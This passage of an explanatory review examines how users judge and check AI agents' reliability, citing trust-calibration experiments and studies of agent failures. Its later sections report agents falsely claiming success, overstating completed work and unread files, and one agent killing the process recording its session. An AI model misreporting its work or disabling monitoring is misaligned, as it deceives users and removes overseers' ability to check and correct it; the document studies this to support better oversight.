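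Much of this underweighting comes from small samples. Participants typically drew only about 15 outcomes, split between the two options. Someone who draws seven outcomes from a gamble with a 10% chance of loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, and can then ignore it without misjudging the evidence they have. But in a 2009 study by Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart, some underweighting remained even when people were made to draw samples in which rare outcomes appeared exactly as often as their probabilities implied.

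An AI agent can easily produce a misleading record of this kind. Suppose it fails on 0.5% of tasks, its failures are independent, and users notice every one. The chance of seeing no failures in 200 tasks is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Among 1,000 users who each give it 200 tasks, about 367 will see no failures, 369 will see one, and 264 will see two or more. Although they all use the same agent, the first group may think it never fails, while the last group may think it fails at least twice as often as it does.

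A record without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent that fails 3% of the time would complete about one in 21 sets of 100 tasks without a failure, so 100 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate near 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.5%, a user would need about 600 runs without a failure. Updating the agent partway through would weaken that evidence, because the earlier runs would come from a different system.

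Missed failures make the agent's record look even better. If a user checks every output but each check has only a 50% chance of revealing a failure, the chance of seeing none in 200 tasks rises from 37% to 61%. A user who has stopped checking may see only the failures that cause trouble later, so they learn little more about the agent as the record gets longer.

No study in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested directly whether people underweight an AI agent's rare failures. Participants in the gambling experiments could see when they had sampled a loss, whereas a user may accept faulty code from an agent and count it as a success. Users would therefore probably underweight an agent's failures even more.

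### When checking less is rational

Neville Moray's case for infrequent monitoring also challenged how researchers talked about complacency. He called people complacent only if they looked less often than the best rate, which depends on how likely a failure is and how serious it would be to miss it. He called people who looked more often sceptical, and those who looked at the best rate "eutactic". To prove complacency, an experimenter must therefore work out how often people ought to look and show that they looked less often.

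The rule that a check is worthwhile when its expected saving exceeds its cost makes the objection precise. With *c* for the cost of a check, *d* for its chance of catching a failure and *L* for the loss avoided, the rule sets a minimum failure rate *p*:

*p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*)

If a check costs $5 and catches half of all failures, and each failure it catches would have cost $1,000, checking saves money only when the agent fails on more than 5 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 1%, of tasks. For an agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks, each $5 check saves an average of $2.50. A supervisor who never checked this agent would miss every failure but still lose less money than one who checked every task. If each failure cost $10,000 instead, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and each check would save an average of $25.

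However, the user does not know that the failure rate is 0.5%, so early checks help to estimate it as well as to catch failures. Suppose the user starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. If checks caught every failure, the expected failure rate after 100 clean results would be 1/102, just below the 1% threshold. Because these checks catch only half of failures, the expected rate is still about 2%, and it takes about 200 clean results to bring it down to 1%. A user who starts with a better opinion of the agent could reasonably stop checking sooner.

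Moray's objection can explain much of what happened in the laboratory. Bailey and Scerbo's participants monitored less well when the system was more reliable, which lowers *p*, and when the displays were harder to read, which raises *c* or lowers *d*. Under the rule, people should check less in both cases. People in Molloy and Parasuraman's simulation had two other tasks that needed constant attention, and missing the one failure had little consequence for them, so missing it is weak evidence that they divided their attention badly. Neither experiment specified how much a missed failure mattered, so nobody can calculate how much checking would have been too little.

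The objection explains the drivers less well, because watching the road takes almost no effort. If we value the effort of a glance at one cent, and the glance has a 90% chance of catching the failure and preventing a $10,000 crash, looking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a failure is above about one in 900,000. The drivers knew that the simulator could not hurt them, which made their real loss much smaller. But if they had seen the gap and were waiting for the car to brake, they had already made the effort to look and failed to act on what they saw. Moray's objection also has difficulty explaining the controllers, since looking for conflicts was part of their job and a missed conflict could have meant a collision if the traffic had been real.

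The rule also doesn't excuse all of the misses in visual search. It can justify a shorter look at each image when targets are rare, but the radiologists in the screening clinic were looking for cancers, and missing a cancer can do serious harm. The low-prevalence effect also makes the rule harder to apply, because *d*, the chance that a check catches a failure, falls when failures are rare, which makes checking less worthwhile. If rarity cuts *d* from 93% to 70%, as it did in the luggage experiment, the threshold for a $5 check against a $1,000 loss rises from 0.54% to 0.71%.

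Underweighting leads to a different mistake, in which the user applies the rule correctly but with too low a failure rate. Suppose the agent fails on 0.5% of tasks and each failure costs $10,000. A user who sees 200 clean runs and concludes that the agent never fails will skip every check, losing an average of $20 more per task than if they had checked. But 200 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, which is fifteen times the threshold for checking.

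Anthropic's test of Claude Code, in which only 13.6% of developers refused a planted dangerous command, falls between these cases. Suppose that reading a command takes five seconds, worth about ten cents of a programmer's time, and that reading it gives a 50% chance of preventing a $1,000 loss. Reading every command is then worthwhile if more than one in 5,000 is dangerous. A developer who has approved thousands of harmless commands might reasonably believe the rate is lower.

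Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on who pays for the failure. Suppose a failure loses $1,000, of which the developer pays $100 and the employer pays the rest. A $5 check that catches half of all failures is then worth it to the developer only if the agent fails more than 10% of the time, although the threshold for the two together is still 1%. If the agent fails on 5% of tasks, the developer has no financial reason to check, and the employer loses money on average for each unchecked task.

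## How trust changes after each success and failure

Each new result can change a user's estimate of how often an AI agent fails. Psychologists have measured how far people's estimates move after a single success or failure, and how long the effect of a failure lasts. Users whose estimates move a lot will react strongly to one failure and soon forget it, while those whose estimates move less will take longer to notice that an agent has become worse.

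### Two ways to learn from results

The simplest model of this learning is the delta rule. Let *R* be a person's current estimate of a system's reliability and *o* the latest outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The estimate then moves part of the way towards the outcome:

*R* becomes *R* + *a*(*o* − *R*)

The learning rate *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate *R* moves after each result. If *a* is 0.1 and *R* is 0.95, one failure lowers *R* to 0.95 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.95), or 0.855. Each success then closes a tenth of the gap to 1, so it takes about ten successes for *R* to return to 0.95. Older results count for less, and with *a* at 0.1, the last seven results make up about half of the estimate.

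Bayesian counting gives every result the same weight. The person keeps a running total of successes and failures, which can start with some imaginary results to represent their prior opinion. After one failure, someone who had counted 95 successes in 100 results would lower their trust from 0.95 to 95/101, or about 0.94. That is a tenth of the drop under the delta rule, but it still takes 19 more successes to return to 0.95.

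Counting works best if the system never changes. After an update, a rule that gives less weight to old results can be more accurate, but its estimates are also noisier. For an agent that is always 95% reliable, a delta-rule estimate with *a* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

Under both rules, one failure outweighs many successes when the system is reliable. If a person estimates its reliability at 0.95, the delta rule changes that estimate 19 times as much after a failure as after a success. The rule treats both outcomes alike, but the change is larger after a failure because the person expected a success. A large drop in trust and a slow recovery in an experiment therefore don't prove that people give failures extra weight.

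Both rules also assume that the person sees what happened. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Despite 4,286 automated tests, in at least 28 cases the sign of an error never reached a person in a form they could act on. Under the delta rule, a user who mistakes such a failure for a success will raise their estimate from 0.95 to 0.955 instead of lowering it to 0.855.

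### How people's estimates follow a system

Strickland et al. (2024) compared models of this kind using data from 240 students in three experiments, which Hutchinson and colleagues published in 2022. The students classified ships on a map with the help of an automated adviser. For each ship, they gave their own answer, saw the adviser's answer, accepted or rejected it, and learned the correct one. They then used a slider to rate how likely they thought the adviser was to get the next ship right.

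The adviser's reliability usually changed partway through, and nobody warned the students. In the first experiment, it began at 90% or 60% and moved to 75% after 40 ships. In the second experiment, it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for two groups and stayed at 75% for a third. In the last experiment, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then recovered.

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent outcome strongly influenced them (a recency effect). The estimates also tended to be too low. In the last experiment, the experimenters told students that the adviser had been 90% reliable in the past, but the starting estimates that best fitted their answers averaged between 77% and 84%. This may be partly because the slider returned to 50% before each judgement, which could have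 pulled answers towards the middle.

The best model overall, and in seven of the eight conditions, used two delta rules at the same time, one slow and one fast. In this model, the person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. Across the conditions, the average learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 for the slow rule and from 0.11 to 0.44 for the fast rule.

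For the students whose adviser began at 95%, the average rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the average threshold was 0.30. Suppose both estimates are at 0.95 when the adviser fails. The slow estimate falls to 0.92 and the fast one to 0.62. The gap is just over the threshold, so the person answers 0.62. After one success, the fast estimate rises to 0.75, the gap falls below the threshold, and the answer returns to 0.92. If both estimates had started at 0.90, the gap would have stayed below the threshold and the answer would have fallen only to 0.87. A slightly higher opinion of the adviser before a failure can therefore lead to a much larger drop after it.

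Among students whose answers clearly favoured one model, simple counting was the best model for no more than 9% in any condition. This doesn't prove that the students were unreasonable, since recent results deserve more weight when reliability may change. Students whose adviser stayed at 75% also reacted strongly to the latest result, but they couldn't have known it would stay there.

The two-speed model did not describe everyone well either. It was the best fit for 17% to 48% of the clearly classified students, depending on the condition. When the adviser's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, its error rate tripled for 40 ships, yet a model with no learning best fit the answers of 47% of the classified students. Some of them may have paid little attention to the slider.

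### Recovery after a failure

After a failure, trust can recover differently from a user's estimate of the system's reliability. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray asked people to run a simulated plant with an automatic pump that sometimes failed. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) cites the study as evidence that trust recovers slowly, while *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) says that trust recovered promptly once the system worked again. Both could be right if trust began to rise at once but took many trials to return to its old level.

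When the pump failed on every trial, trust eventually began to rise. The delta rule cannot produce this, because each failure would push the estimate closer to zero. The participants may have become used to the fault and learned to work around it, as operators did in the plant studies that Lee and See reviewed. Trust therefore seems to depend both on how often people expect a failure and on whether they can cope with it.

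Reichenbach and colleagues gave 88 engineering students an aid that diagnosed faults in a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. Students could look up the data behind each diagnosis, and the experimenters warned them that the aid was imperfect. For half the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one.

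Among the students who received 20 correct diagnoses, an early failure caused a sharp fall in trust that was still visible after the first five. Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to offset one failure. This figure is rough because students rated their trust only between half-hour blocks, and the last rating before the final failure came after about 15 correct diagnoses. Trust ratings are not probabilities, but 20 is close to the 19 successes that someone who judged reliability by counting successes and failures would need to offset one failure at 95% reliability. The slow recovery is therefore weak evidence that people give failures special weight.

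Students who had seen an early failure checked the aid more than the others throughout the session, even as their trust recovered. They looked up 97.4% of the data they needed to verify the correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. When the aid failed at the end, two of the 44 students with an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 without one. Five of these eleven students accepted it even after opening all the data that contradicted the aid.

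Students were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Among those without an early failure, six of 22 accepted it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. These numbers are too small to show that a longer run reduces acceptance, but they don't support the idea that carelessness builds steadily with each success.

### Does the first failure matter most?

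In 2002 Christopher Wickens and Xidong Xu argued that the first failure can reduce trust and reliance more than later ones, depending largely on what people have heard about the system beforehand. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity in people watching automated agents make errors, uses the term "first-failure effect" differently, describing the first failure as an anchor that strongly influences how people deal with the system afterwards. These effects may not occur together, since a failure could cause a large drop in trust without a lasting influence, or a small drop with one.

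The spacecraft experiment offers some support for both versions. The second failure lowered trust less than the first, and the first left students more careful for the rest of the session. But their trust was still lower than that of students without an early failure, so it had less far to fall the second time. The delta rule predicts a small difference for the same reason. With *a* at 0.1 and an estimate of 0.99, one failure lowers the estimate by 0.099, and a second right after it lowers the estimate by 0.089.

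Sanchez tested how people react to successive errors in a simulated farm vehicle with a collision alarm. The main experiment had 120 participants, half of them older adults. Participants could press a key to look outside and check whether an alarm was right. For every participant, the alarm made 11 errors in 240 events, so it was 95.4% reliable. The errors came in the first half of the hour, in the second half or throughout. Sanchez calls this timing the "distribution of errors".

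When the alarm had worked perfectly for the first half-hour, more people checked it after its first error. In groups of ten younger adults, three more people checked the next alarm after a first false alarm than had checked the one before, and five more did so after a first missed obstacle. When errors occurred throughout the hour, the first one made almost no difference. Sanchez thought these participants had expected little of the alarm from the start, since many were already checking it in the first minute. With such small groups, the result is only suggestive. One earlier study had supported a first-failure effect, and another had found none.

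The timing of the errors tests more clearly whether people judge reliability by counting results, because someone who counted every result would have given the same estimate in all three conditions. People trusted the alarm least when the errors came in the second half, shortly before they gave their ratings. They also estimated that it was less reliable in that condition, but the difference was significant only for older adults. Younger adults gave similar estimates whenever the errors came, which is consistent with counting, although their trust still varied.

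Recency may explain this, but the late errors could also have disappointed people more because they followed half an hour of perfect performance. People checked more when errors came throughout the hour than when they all came in the first half, even though trust was similar in those two conditions. A low trust rating just after a failure is therefore a poor predictor of how much a person will check over a longer period.

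### Giving up on an algorithm

A large enough loss of trust can lead people to reject a system that would have helped them. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, often their own. One task was to use application data to predict how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

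Dietvorst and colleagues argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake, which they called algorithm aversion. A delta rule could describe this difference with a higher learning rate for an algorithm's failures than for a person's. A single learning rate could explain why people lose confidence after an error, but not why they lose it faster in an algorithm.

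Later experiments did not always find this aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. This does not directly contradict the 2015 result, because their participants had generally not watched the algorithm fail. A 2021 experiment by Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues is harder to reconcile with it. People predicted whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with access to an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. They used the algorithm more as they gained experience, despite its errors.

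The difference may come from how often people could change their minds. Dietvorst's participants made one choice after watching a batch of forecasts, while those in the share-price experiment chose again in every round and saw the result. Someone who abandons an AI agent after a bad first week is like Dietvorst's participants, because they will not see its later successes. Under the delta rule, their low estimate of the agent will therefore not change.

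People can also underuse a system without rejecting it. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. Their performance with the aid fell furthest short of the best possible when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their dependence enough as the aid improved, which is consistent with underestimating good systems, as Hutchinson's students did.

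### When a system gets worse without warning

A system can also become less reliable without any one failure standing out. In the 2026 experiment on unannounced falls in reliability, Tan and colleagues had people inspect phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Participants usually had 60 practice cases to learn how good the aid was. Over the next 100 cases, they judged each of the aid's answers and pressed a button if they thought its overall reliability had fallen.

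*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* fits a model to these reports and estimates the following chances that a typical participant had pressed the button.

| Starting reliability | Fall in reliability | Reported within 20 cases | Reported within 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 2% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 91% |
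| 90% | None | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 94% |

When accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the number of errors doubles, yet only about one person in seven would have reported the fall within 20 cases. Tan and colleagues also calculated that for half of people to report a fall within 20 cases, accuracy would have to drop by about 18 points from 75%, or 16 points from 90%. Both figures are extrapolations, because the largest fall in the experiment was ten points. Within 100 cases, a drop of 2.5 points from 75%, or 4.6 points from 90%, would be enough.

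The smaller figure for the 75% aid comes at least partly from people's greater readiness to press the button, so it may not mean that they watch a mediocre system more carefully. With that aid, 31% of people would have reported a fall when there was none, compared with 9% with the better aid.

The delta rule helps explain why small falls in reliability are hard to notice. For a system that is 90% reliable, an estimate with *a* at 0.1 has a standard deviation of about seven points, which can easily hide a five-point fall. Lowering *a* to 0.02 reduces this noise to about three points, but the estimate then takes 34 cases to move halfway to the new level. A person with both a fast and a slow estimate could react to a sudden collapse without overreacting to every error, but would still be slow to notice a small decline.

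Tan's participants knew that the aid might get worse, and their task was to watch for this. People who use an AI agent for ordinary work would probably take longer to notice a decline, because they may not be looking for one and may not check every result.

### What these models predict for an agent that rarely fails

Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of tasks and its user eventually learns of every failure, including those on tasks they did not check. The user updates their estimate of the agent's success rate by the delta rule, with *a* at 0.1. After a long run of successes, the estimate is close to 100%, which is slightly too high. A failure then lowers it to about 90%, which is much too low. After 29 successes, the estimate passes the true rate of 99.5% and is too high again. Failures are 200 tasks apart on average, so the user is overconfident most of the time.

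Being half a percentage point too confident can matter a great deal when failures are expensive. With the earlier $5 check and a $10,000 loss, checking is worthwhile when the failure rate is above 0.1%. The agent's actual rate is 0.5%, so the user should check every task. But their estimate drops from 10% just after a failure to below 0.1% after 44 successes, and they then stop checking. The chance that the next failure comes within those 44 tasks is 1 − 0.995⁴⁴, or about 20%, so roughly four out of five failures will come after the user has stopped checking.

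The two-speed model predicts a deeper drop and a longer period of mild doubt. With the average rates and threshold from the students whose adviser began at 95%, a failure would lower the estimate from nearly 100% to 65%. One success would bring it back to 97%, but the slow learner would then need about 111 more successes to bring the expected failure rate below 0.1%. This user would check for longer, but about 57% of failures would still come after they stopped checking.

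Nobody appears to have tested these predictions with an agent this reliable. In Hutchinson's experiments, even the best adviser failed about once in 20 cases. The students in the spacecraft experiment kept checking after their trust had begun to recover, but they saw at most 20 correct diagnoses in a row. Even the user with the single delta rule would still be checking after 20 successes.

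## How noticeable and hidden failures affect use

A failure lowers a user's trust in an AI agent only if the user notices it and blames the agent. Failure salience is how easily a user notices a failure. A garbled web page has high salience because anyone who opens it can see the damage, while a wrong figure in a plausible table has low salience because it looks correct. Even when users notice a failure, they may blame their own vague instructions or another program.

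If an agent fails on a share *p* of tasks, and its user notices a share *s* of those failures and blames the agent for a share *b* of the ones they notice, the failure rate they attribute to the agent is *p* × *s* × *b*. For example, an agent that fails on 10% of tasks will seem to fail on 4% if its user notices half of the failures and blames it for 80% of those. An agent that fails on 5% of tasks will also seem to fail on 4% if its user notices every failure and blames it for the same 80%.

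### False alarms and misses

Much of the evidence on how noticeable failures are comes from warning systems. These systems can fail by warning when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by not warning when something is (a miss). False alarms are easy to notice because the user looks for the problem and finds nothing. After a miss, the user may learn of the problem only from the damage, or never. This fits the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, in which people overlooked misses more often than false alarms.

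Compliance is acting when a system gives a warning, such as braking when a collision alarm sounds. Researchers who study alarms use "reliance" in a narrow sense, for not acting when the system is silent, as when a driver stops watching the road because the alarm is quiet. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for this, since reliance in general covers acting on any output without checking it.

False alarms give people a reason to doubt an aid's warnings, while misses make it harder to assume that all is well when there is no warning. Misses are also harder to notice, so it is difficult to tell whether people respond to what an error means or to how visible it is. To separate these effects, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made both types of error equally noticeable. They had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance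 aid prone to either misses or false alarms.

Both types of error lowered trust by a similar amount, but participants complied more with the warnings of the aid prone to misses and relied more on the silence of the aid prone to false alarms. Two people could therefore give an aid the same low trust rating even though one ignores its warnings and the other double-checks whenever it is silent.

Other experiments have found that false alarms do more harm than misses. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, cite evidence that people underuse aids prone to false alarms more than aids prone to misses, even when the errors look alike. They tested whether people simply prefer an aid that shares their bias. Participants screened simulated baggage under a points system that encouraged them to be cautious about reporting threats, quick to report them,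 or neutral. They did not tend to agree more with an aid that shared their bias.

People can become more careful if they notice an automated system's misses. In a 2020 experiment, 48 people drove through a simulated suburb in a car that could brake automatically but needed them to watch for failures. When the braking system was less sensitive to hazards, drivers were more vigilant and coped better with a potentially fatal failure. Ye, Liu and Butz found that higher trust correlated with poorer situation awareness when people shared control with a vehicle.

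AI agents also give warnings, for example when they stop to ask permission or report a problem. An agent that asks about harmless steps is giving false alarms, and its user may learn to approve requests without reading them. This could help explain why so few developers refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's test of Claude Code. An agent that takes a risky step without asking has produced a miss. In the drone experiment, people relied less on the aid's silence when it was prone to misses, but the experimenters had made those misses easy to notice. Users who don't see their agent's misses have no such reason to become more careful.

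### Judging reliability from visible errors

People can misjudge a system's reliability even when they see every error. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's experience with a decision aid, and how noticeable its errors are, affect the sensitivity and calibration of their estimates. Sensitivity, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution, means giving higher estimates to more reliable aids.

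*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) found that people were sensitive to reliability but not always well calibrated. In two experiments, students decided whether to close a school, which was the right choice if at least six inches of snow fell. They saw an automated forecast, made their decision, and then learned how much snow had fallen and whether the forecast had pointed to the right choice. Each student made 20 decisions, ten with the forecast alone and ten with added icons and a map showing the weather data behind it. The forecasts pointed to the right choice either 70% or 90% of the time.

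Students whose forecasts were wrong 30% of the time put the error rate at about 32% on average in both experiments. Those whose forecasts were wrong 10% of the time put it at 16% in one experiment and 18% in the other. Students could tell which forecasts were more accurate, but they overestimated the error rate of the better ones. With only two errors in 20 forecasts, remembering one too many would raise a student's estimate from 10% to 15%.

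Short also tested whether the cause of an error matters, since people might forgive a forecaster more readily for unpredictable weather than for a miscalculation. In the unpredictable-weather experiment, the data always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. In the miscalculation experiment, the data matched the snow that fell, so a student who read the data correctly could have spotted the wrong forecasts in advance.

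The cause of the errors made little difference. Students followed the forecasts about equally often in both experiments, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Their final trust was lower in the miscalculation experiment, but the difference seems to have come mostly from the forecasts without weather data, which were the same in both experiments.

Few students seem to have used the data to catch miscalculations. When forecasts were 70% reliable, someone who read the data perfectly would have rejected the wrong 30% and made every decision correctly. Students with these forecasts followed them about 82% of the time, and seeing the data did not make them significantly more accurate. Several said the data confused them. As on the Royal Majesty, the evidence of failure was on the screen, but people could not readily use it.

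Short counts people as relying too much on a 70% reliable forecast if they follow it more than 70% of the time. This is overreliance only if they can tell which forecasts are wrong. If they can't, someone who follows every forecast will be right 70% of the time, while someone who follows a random 70% of them and rejects the rest will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

In the unpredictable-weather experiment, supporting data raised students' trust in each forecast as they read it but made their decisions less accurate. About 55% of them thought the forecasters who showed data were more accurate, although those who didn't were equally reliable. An AI agent's account of its own work could similarly mislead people if it makes the work look better supported without making errors easier to find.

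### Errors on easy tasks

Errors also stand out when people could easily have done the task themselves. In 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson ran two experiments in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. In one, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the other, it missed targets or raised false alarms, either on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy trials.

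When the aid made errors on easy trials, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. A machine can be bad at tasks that people find easy and still be good at harder ones. Rejecting the aid on difficult trials would make sense if it worked like a person, since someone who overlooks an obvious target will probably overlook a hidden one.

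Generative AI often has this uneven mix of abilities, which researchers call a jagged frontier. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to discourage use more than errors on hard tasks would. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

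Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would write the prompts themselves and earn $0.50 for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Bidding lower reduced the chance of getting to use the tool but not the price, so people had good reason to bid what they thought using it was worth.

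The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid an average of $0.23, and those who saw errors on hard ones bid $0.25, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The bids were low, and they changed less than the tool's success rate. To someone indifferent to risk, a 90% chance of winning $0.50 is worth $0.45, and a 50% chance is worth $0.25. The average bids after one and five errors correspond to chances of 54% and 42%, a drop of 12 percentage points, while the tool's success rate fell by 40. Participants may have disliked risk or doubted their own prompts, so the bids do not prove that they misjudged the tool.

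Errors on easy trials may have mattered more in the 2006 results partly because they were easier to notice. People can often see for themselves that an aid has missed the target on an easy trial, but they may not notice a miss on a difficult one. *Learning From the Slips of Others* also notes that an automated system's errors stand out when the task is easy. Anthis and colleagues showed participants the result of every attempt and then a summary of the tool's performance, so errors on hard diagrams were as visible as errors on easy ones. If easy errors damage trust mainly because people notice more of them, showing every error should reduce the difference.

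The experiments also measured different things. Madhavan and colleagues found that easy errors made people less willing to agree with the aid on difficult trials, while the diagram experiment averaged bids across diagrams of varying difficulty. Easy errors did affect some beliefs in the diagram experiment. Relative to their earlier ratings, people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be were slightly lower after they saw easy errors than after they saw hard ones.

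People may also have become used to AI that fails at simple things. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while those with more exposure did not. This comparison was exploratory and needs a separate test. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. Both patterns in their experiment were fairly easy to see.

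The bidding result does not rule out a real penalty for easy errors. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true difference could be as large as three or four cents, which would match or exceed the effect of two extra errors.

### Failures behind a report of success

Some AI agent failures are obvious. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. The most common complaint, at 15% of the failures, was that an agent kept running without making progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

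Another 10% of the failures involved agents that misreported what they had done. In one case, an agent said it had updated 15 files, and the user discovered only later that it had not updated one of them. Reddit posts cannot show how common such failures are, because people do not complain about failures they have not noticed.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* by randomly sampling real programming sessions and comparing agents' reports with the records of their work. Of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. This figure measures problems in the reports rather than failures in the work, since an agent can complete a task and still misdescribe what it did.

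They also studied cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they classified, 69% overstated the agent's success. In one session, a program could not find its database tables. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist before anything needed them, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user complained, the agent found that its routine was discarding every database command because each block of commands began with a comment.

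Handling these problems took an average of 4.3 more user turns and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. But they could react only to the false claims they caught.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 68% of runs. In 59% to 96% of these runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted in runs where they overclaimed than in runs where they opened every file.

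Whether a failure stays hidden depends partly on the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents' reasoning overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of tasks because failing tests and error messages caught the mistakes. Agents faked success most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check. A programmer might therefore learn to trust an agent on work where tests catch its mistakes, then give it research tasks that have no such tests.

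A correct result can also hide harm. The same study found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required and 75% of which were irreversible. In one run, an agent killed the process that was recording its session, yet the task still counted as solved, so a user who looked only at the finished work would have seen a success.

Agents can also fail unnoticed on easy tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls it a "false success" when an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the system shows that it has not. In AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, 76% of failures by the types of agent that explicitly signal completion were false successes. False success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after little exploration. Users probably check easy tasks least, so they may miss errors that would have damaged their trust.

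### Underusing and overtrusting the same agent

If the failures that users notice are mostly trivial and the ones they miss are serious, their experience will mislead them about where an agent is useful. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate types of failure described in short scenarios. The users generally expected the types they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability). On a five-point scale of seriousness, asking for permission unnecessarily scored 1.9 and bypassing security controls scored 4.2. The study measured what users expected to notice, not what they noticed, and some may have rated a failure as serious because it sounded hard to notice.

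Users' recall may be a poor guide to which failures they have experienced. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery said they had experienced it, but none of the 73 participants had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure. Across the 23 types of failure, how often people recalled a type unprompted was almost unrelated to how often they recognised it from a scenario.

People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious, easier to notice and less of a reason to stop delegating than people who had not. They may have learned how to deal with it. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so their ratings may reflect milder, more visible cases.

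For example, a user might have an agent that writes emails and prepares financial summaries. One email in five contains an awkward phrase, which the user always notices. One summary in twenty contains a wrong figure, but the user discovers only a tenth of these errors. The agent therefore seems to fail on 20% of emails and 0.5% of summaries. The user goes back to writing emails by hand and stops checking the summaries.

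Both decisions are mistakes. If an email takes ten minutes to write, and reading the agent's draft and fixing an awkward phrase take a minute each, the agent reduces the average time to 1.2 minutes. A user who gives it up loses almost 15 hours over 100 emails. If a wrong figure costs $1,000, the $5 check described earlier, which catches half of all errors, is worthwhile at error rates above 1%. At the actual rate of 5%, each check would save an average of $20, but at the 0.5% rate the user sees, it would appear to lose $2.50.

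Separate estimates for each task normally help a user decide where to check, but here they misdirect the user, who can see nearly all of the agent's failures on emails and hardly any on summaries. If the user handled equal numbers of emails and summaries and kept a single estimate for both, the agent would seem to fail about 10% of the time. The user would then check the summaries, but only because the awkward emails had made them suspicious.

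## How people learn where a system fails

A user who keeps separate estimates of the agent's reliability for emails and summaries has begun to learn its error boundary. A finer boundary would help more. If the user knew that the wrong figures came only from scanned documents, they could check only the summaries of scans. In experiments, people have learned such boundaries from experience, but they struggle when a system also makes errors on cases it usually gets right.

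### Simple boundaries and random ones

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an error boundary as a rule that separates inputs the system gets right from those it gets wrong. Users have their own rule for when to trust the system, which is part of their mental model of it. Where the two rules disagree, users accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

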